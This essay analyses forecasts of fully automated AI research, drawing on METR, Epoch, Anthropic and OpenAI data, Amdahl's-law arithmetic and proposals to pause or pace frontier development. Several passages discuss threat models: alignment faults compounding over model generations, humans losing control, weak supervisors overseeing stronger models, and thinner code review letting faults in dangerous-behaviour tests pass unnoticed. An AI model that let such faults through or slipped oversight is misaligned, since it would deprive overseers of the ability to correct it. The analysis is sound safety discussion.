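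METR's later results point in the same direction. In its pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people spent eight hours making a model-training script run faster, using either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times from changing the model alone. But running time is very easy to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, which is part of its own researchers' job, the staff found none of the evaluations useful.

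The same article quotes Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*. He welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models did worse on open-ended work.

### Mostly engineering

Clark responds to this kind of worry by arguing that AI research needs less judgement than people think. He sees it as mostly closer to building with Lego than to discovering general relativity. Apart from rare ideas like the transformer, he considers the work "meat and potatoes" engineering. A researcher's intuition helps in choosing which settings to vary, but a program can partly do even that by searching. He concludes that AI can already automate large parts of AI engineering, perhaps all of it, and that it could advance itself without being very creative, though more slowly.

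Herbie Bradley, who also writes about automated AI researchers, draws a different conclusion from the same evidence. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports his view that models will take over the work of junior research scientists but not research taste, or the ability to plan a long-term agenda that leads through several breakthroughs.

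How much this matters depends on how researchers spend their time. If engineering takes 80% of it and AI reduces that part to nothing, research goes at most five times as fast, because the other 20% takes as long as before. If engineering takes only 20%, the limit is 1.25 times. A fivefold speed-up would be a huge change for the industry, but a person would still have to do the remaining fifth of the work, and Clark's forecast is about research with no human involved. His argument about engineering therefore supports a large speed-up much better than it supports his 60% forecast.

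He also counted the industry's intentions as evidence. OpenAI wanted an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and a startup called Recursive Superintelligence had raised $500 million to automate AI research. He thought so much investment would surely lead to at least some progress.

### Creativity after the autumn of 2026

Clark gave 2027 only a 30% chance because he thought AI research needed some creative, unorthodox insights, and models had not yet produced any in a "transformative and major way". His best examples in May were modest. Mathematicians had used a Gemini model on about 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős and got 13 solutions, of which they considered one mildly interesting. He also thought it was a slightly bad sign that people still cited Move 37, a surprising move that AlphaGo played in 2016, because nothing more impressive had replaced it.

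By the end of November this was badly out of date. An AI system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even roughly optimal solutions to many problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that month that Dana Moshkovitz, an expert who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. In November AI also helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. In *Self-sustaining space economies*, a later issue of his newsletter, Clark wrote that it was rapidly becoming unremarkable for computers to extend human knowledge.

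It is less clear whether this carries over to AI research, but the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks it does. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open new fields of mathematics. Patel argues that AI companies don't need it to. Mathematicians want to understand things, so they value one good new concept more than a long list of settled conjectures. A company training models mainly wants to know whether a change makes the model better, and a long list of changes that do would be very useful to it. Patel adds that the transformer combined ideas other researchers had already published, and that someone could have found it about two years earlier.

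This is a good argument, but it leaves out how much computing it takes to check a result. A computer can check a formal proof quickly and with certainty, but the benefits of some training methods appear only in a very large run. A model can try thousands of approaches to a mathematics problem, but doing the same in AI research can take far more computing, so choosing what to try matters more. Skill in mathematics also doesn't always come with skill in engineering. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch's mathematics index but scored below Fable 5.1 on its software index.

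Epoch's November results show the weakness that Clark had in mind. Hong (2026) tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task. In research tasks, they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which would be a serious fault in a system that had to decide which of its own experiments to believe. Epoch studies AI and doesn't train frontier models, so its tasks only roughly approximate a laboratory's. The models' scores are also rising quickly. Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, three weeks after Epoch had reported 65% for the previous version.

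The autumn's mathematical results refute Clark's reservation as he worded it, because a new construction that settles a famous conjecture is creative by any ordinary standard. But people still chose the conjectures, and models did badly at that part of research in both Epoch's and METR's tests. By Clark's own reasoning, he should raise his 30% estimate for 2027, but probably by less than the mathematical results alone would suggest.

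### Lower and higher estimates

Greenblatt, writing before Clark's essay, put the chance of full automation of AI R&D by the end of 2028 at about 26%, less than half of Clark's figure. He had raised his estimate from about 15% because recent models had beaten his expectations and he had seen them finish enormous software tasks. He did not go higher because he thought taste and judgement were improving much more slowly than general ability, and that at the current rate models were at least several years from matching the best human experts in using expensive experiments.

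Some of the gap may come from definitions. Greenblatt counts AI R&D as fully automated when firing all the humans would slow it by only about 5%. A system that could train a successor alone would meet Clark's definition even if its developer still worked much faster with people. Greenblatt also gave a 30% chance to a weaker milestone, at which a company would lose less by firing every human in AI research than by going back to the AI of 2020. That is still half of Clark's 60%, so definitions can't explain all of the gap.

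In November Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records Kokotajlo saying that full automation of AI research was slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027. Erdil gave a 10–20% chance over the next three years to a later and larger event, a software intelligence explosion that fits perhaps ten years of progress into six months. He did not think the evidence justified a higher number. He mainly doubted that r, the return on research effort, would be high enough. None of Clark's benchmarks measures r, so Erdil could accept Clark's 60% and still expect no explosion.

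### Compounding errors

Clark cares about the date because of what he thinks could follow. Alignment methods that work now may fail once AI systems are much smarter than the people or programs supervising them. He adds that errors could build up over generations of successors. If an alignment technique is 99.9% accurate each time, then

0.999^50 ≈ 0.95 and 0.999^500 ≈ 0.61,

so after 500 generations there would be only about a 61% chance that everything was still in order.

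The sum is right, but it assumes that each generation has the same small chance of going wrong, independently of the others, and that nobody ever repairs a fault. Repair changes the result a great deal. Imagine many separate lines of models. At each step one sound model in a thousand produces a faulty successor, as in Clark's example, but developers also catch and repair a tenth of the faulty ones. If s is the share of sound models, the share in the next generation is

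0.999s + 0.1(1 − s).

The value of s settles at 0.1 ÷ 0.101, or about 99%, where the two flows balance. It gets there within 50 generations and stays there, however long the chain is.

The assumptions could also understate the danger. A faulty model might help to check its successor and let the fault through. If repairs became as rare as new faults, at one in a thousand, only half of models would be free of faults in the long run. The risk may also rise as models become harder to supervise. If it starts at one in a thousand but grows by 10% with each generation, and nobody repairs anything, the chance of getting through 50 generations without a fault is about 30%, far worse than Clark's 95%. The example is a fair warning against relying on a technique that is merely very good, but its numbers don't show how large the danger is. That depends mostly on whether people can still find and fix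 faults in systems more capable than themselves.

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued for many years that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. MindStudio's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark* quotes his reply to Clark's forecast: "Then you'll die with the rest of us." He gave a fuller view in August, in a debate with Geoffrey Irving, a former AISI researcher who is now chief scientist at Resolution. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky said that aligning superhuman systems is beyond current human institutions, or anything close to them. Irving signalled strong disagreement. If Yudkowsky is right, nobody will have a technique that is 99.9% accurate on such systems in the first place, so it hardly matters how many generations follow.

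## Evidence from inside AI companies and the case for being able to slow down

Public evidence could not show how much AI speeds up the work at a company that trains frontier models. On 4 June 2026, a month after his 60% forecast, Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro released some of Anthropic's own data in *When AI builds itself*. They use "recursive self-improvement" for a system that can design and develop its successor entirely by itself, which is closer to automated AI R&D as defined earlier. They write that Anthropic does not have such a system and may never have one, but that it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

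### Code and the people who write it

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. The figure counts lines of code, so it is weak evidence of who did the thinking. An engineer may work out what a program must do and check the result without typing any of it.

The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Favaro and Clark call this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

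In March Anthropic also polled 130 people on its research teams. They compared their output using Claude Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without AI, on projects they would have done anyway. The median estimate was four times as much with the model. Favaro and Clark think the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

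Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines and very little explanation, and in about two hours it found the setting responsible and confirmed a fix. This would normally have taken a person two or three days. However, another Claude model judged which sessions had succeeded, based on whether the user's task was clearly done without corrections, so some of the successes may contain mistakes that nobody has noticed yet.

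### Experiments with a fixed goal

Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about 3 times the original speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times the original speed. The speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and Favaro and Clark warn against treating it as a speed-up of real training. The results are better evidence that models have overtaken people at this kind of task.

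In another experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The experiment measured how much of the gap a method closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If those scores were 60 and 80, a method that reached 70 would close half the gap. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing.

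The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents also had about ten times as many working hours as two people have in an ordinary week. The result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. This limitation matters most for Clark's argument, because a supervision method has to work on the successor it is meant to supervise.

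### Choosing the next step

To test research taste, which Clark's critics think models lack, Anthropic used sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had investigated open-ended problems with Claude Code. It picked 129 moments where the researcher had taken a detour that set the work back. It showed various Claude models only what had happened up to that moment and asked each what it would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better step.

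Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, beat the human choice 51% of the time. Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April. With 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of about 8 or 9 percentage points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

The 64% comes from moments Anthropic chose because the researcher was known to have gone wrong, and many reasonable suggestions would beat a known mistake. To check whether the judge simply preferred Claude's ideas, Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher's next step had been strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time. This is some evidence that the judge wasn't just favoring Claude, and it also shows that the models were far from replacing the researchers.

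The two results give a rough idea of how often a researcher would have to go wrong before it made sense to let the model decide everything. Suppose a share q of all decisions are like the bad moments and the rest are like the good ones, and count every moment that the model did not win as a loss. The model's overall win rate is then

0.64q + 0.20(1 − q),

which reaches 50% only when q is about 0.68. Researchers would have to be making poor choices about two-thirds of the time, and Anthropic's researchers presumably do better than that. A model could still be valuable as a second opinion, but the researcher would need some way of telling when to listen to it.

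Favaro and Clark call the result an early signal and argue that models may eventually acquire research taste, as they did the ability to explain jokes. That is possible, but two scores on one test are weak evidence for it.

### The autumn's figures

Tom's Hardware criticised the June article for not separating AI's contribution to recent progress from the effects of more computing power, more data and human research. This is a serious gap because a company can write eight times as much code without its models improving any faster.

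Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed in September that the company regularly disclose how much of its AI R&D is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D in August, up from under 1% in February. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), "led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt while people supervised. The estimate weights each task by how long it would take a person and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

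In *Research acceleration* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents had finished 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. These rates cover only work that researchers chose to delegate, so they do not mean that AI does 46% of OpenAI's research. The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks also changed, and researchers may simply have become better at choosing what to delegate.

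OpenAI's researchers still complained about the agents' judgement. They sampled some of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and credited those to people, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped to produce key insights for training GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. That contribution is partial, but more interesting than writing code.

METR came closest to answering the criticism from Tom's Hardware. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small METR team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The 1.9 figure ranged from 1.1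 to 2.9 depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included models from other companies.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A year earlier, Clark had urged the public to force AI companies to publish more. Anthropic explained that the redacted details could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable worry for anyone who wants the race to slow down, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's word.

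METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated R&D.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, is that the parts of a job that have not become faster limit the speed of the whole. It is why automating 80% of research makes the whole at most five times as fast. If AI does that 80% ten times faster instead of instantly, the whole job goes

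1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8/10) ≈ 3.6

times as fast.

Under this law, the company staff's median estimate of four times the output can be right only if AI has removed at least three-quarters of the time their work used to take. If AI had sped up only the 26% of R&D that Claude led in August, the total gain would have been at most about 1.35 times. METR's central estimate is higher, so either Claude also saves a lot of time on work that people lead, or one of the numbers is wrong.

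Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, applied similar reasoning to the eightfold increase in code. If every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, and that work takes half of an engineer's time, even instant coding can only double the output. For output to rise eightfold, coding must have taken up at least seven-eighths of the job, or the other work must have sped up too. More likely, engineers now write code that was not worth their time before. Favaro and Clark give an example. In April, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for a type of error, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they would not have been made otherwise, and they did not make the next model arrive four years sooner.

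Anthropic has already run into the limit in code review. An engineer might have spent 32 hours a week writing code and 8 hours reading other people's. If everyone produces eight times as much code, reading it as carefully as before would take that engineer 64 hours a week. The company has to merge less, read less carefully or give some of the reading to AI.

As part of code review, Anthropic now has an automated Claude reviewer check every proposed change before it goes in. When Anthropic tested the reviewer on old code, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Very good engineers had missed those bugs, so the tool is worth having even though it would have missed the rest. When Claude also writes the code, the reviewer may miss the same mistakes that Claude missed while writing it.

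Human review is increasingly the step that holds up the work, so a company under pressure to go faster will want to shorten it. This is a safety problem because less review makes it easier to miss faults in the code that tests new models for dangerous behaviour. Unlike a website bug, which usually breaks something noticeable, such a fault may only make the results look better, and the next model then goes into use with less scrutiny than anyone intended.

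Computing power sets a second limit. If an experiment takes a week to prepare and a week to run, an AI that prepares it instantly only halves the total time. But Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that a naive extrapolation from METR's results puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The trend is based on a few months of data and has a wide error range, so it can't support a date that precise.

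### Three futures

Favaro and Clark describe three ways AI development could go. In one, progress stalls because models never acquire the judgement of a great researcher, or because chips and electricity run short. Existing models would still have large effects as people learned to use them. Favaro and Clark think a stall is unlikely because every ability they can measure has kept improving along the same kind of curve. This evidence is limited because they have the most trouble measuring research judgement, the ability whose absence is most likely to cause a stall.

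In the future they consider most likely, AI does most of the development while people still choose the direction and judge the results. They suggest that a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Their own use of Amdahl's law makes this hard to believe. A hundredfold gain requires that the part left to people was at most 1% of the original work, and a thousandfold gain requires at most 0.1%. Elsewhere in the article, they estimate that setting direction is a "single-digit fraction" of the work. At 5%, the gain could be at most twentyfold.

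In the last future, AI systems build their successors without people, at a pace set by computing power and the discovery of more efficient methods. People mostly oversee and verify. Favaro and Clark are least certain about alignment in this future. Models might find better solutions than people have, or be wise enough to stop if they found none. Or the rare faults in today's models might grow more common and harder to understand with each generation, until people lose control. Favaro and Clark add that much of life would change slowly even in this future. More intelligence cannot, for example, show in a weekend what a drug does over decades.

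### A pause on condition

Favaro and Clark think that slowing down would probably be good if it could work, because it would give society and alignment research time to catch up. They worry that if careful developers slowed down, the least careful ones would overtake them. So they ask for the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, and for research into the systems that would make that option credible. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if those systems existed and other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

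A coordinated pause would require several well-funded companies, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions. They would have to agree in advance on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. Verifying compliance is harder than it was with nuclear missiles, because a training run is easier to hide than a silo and the chips involved have many ordinary uses. A company that cheated could take the lead while the others waited. Favaro and Clark cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that verification can work, but note that such arrangements took decades to build.

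Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, supported the proposal. Some critics wanted Anthropic to pause without waiting for anyone else. Favaro and Clark accept that one company could do this immediately, but say it would mainly change which company leads. This is a fair point about a pause meant to stop the whole field, but it is less convincing about how much Anthropic itself adds to the danger, since a company that helps set the pace also makes its rivals hurry. The proposal also lets Anthropic continue if even one serious competitor refuses to pause. Even if every competitor agreed, Anthropic has made no binding promise to join them.

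On NPR in September, Clark described the difficulty as a collective action problem. Every company may want all of them to slow down but still be unwilling to go first. Governments can solve such problems by setting a rule for everyone, and some people in the industry began asking for one. Clark reported in his newsletter that about 1,337 employees of the main Western AI companies had asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

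OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits on AI development based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any further training. Companies would promise not to pass each limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea on behalf of Anthropic and published the company's own loss curve, but saw drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A developer could therefore stay below the limit and still train a model that was much better at AI research.

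### Six weeks

Dario Amodei had meanwhile moved some way towards Clark's position. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. This position is hard to reconcile with the June article, which says Anthropic would expect to join a temporary pause under the right conditions.

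He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported the announcement the same day. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted better alignment and better protection for the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

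Anthropic did this without any agreement from its rivals, which is more than the June article had said it would do. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Amodei mostly asserts rather than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The value of six weeks depends on that claim, because the time helps only if Anthropic can make real progress on alignment and security before January.
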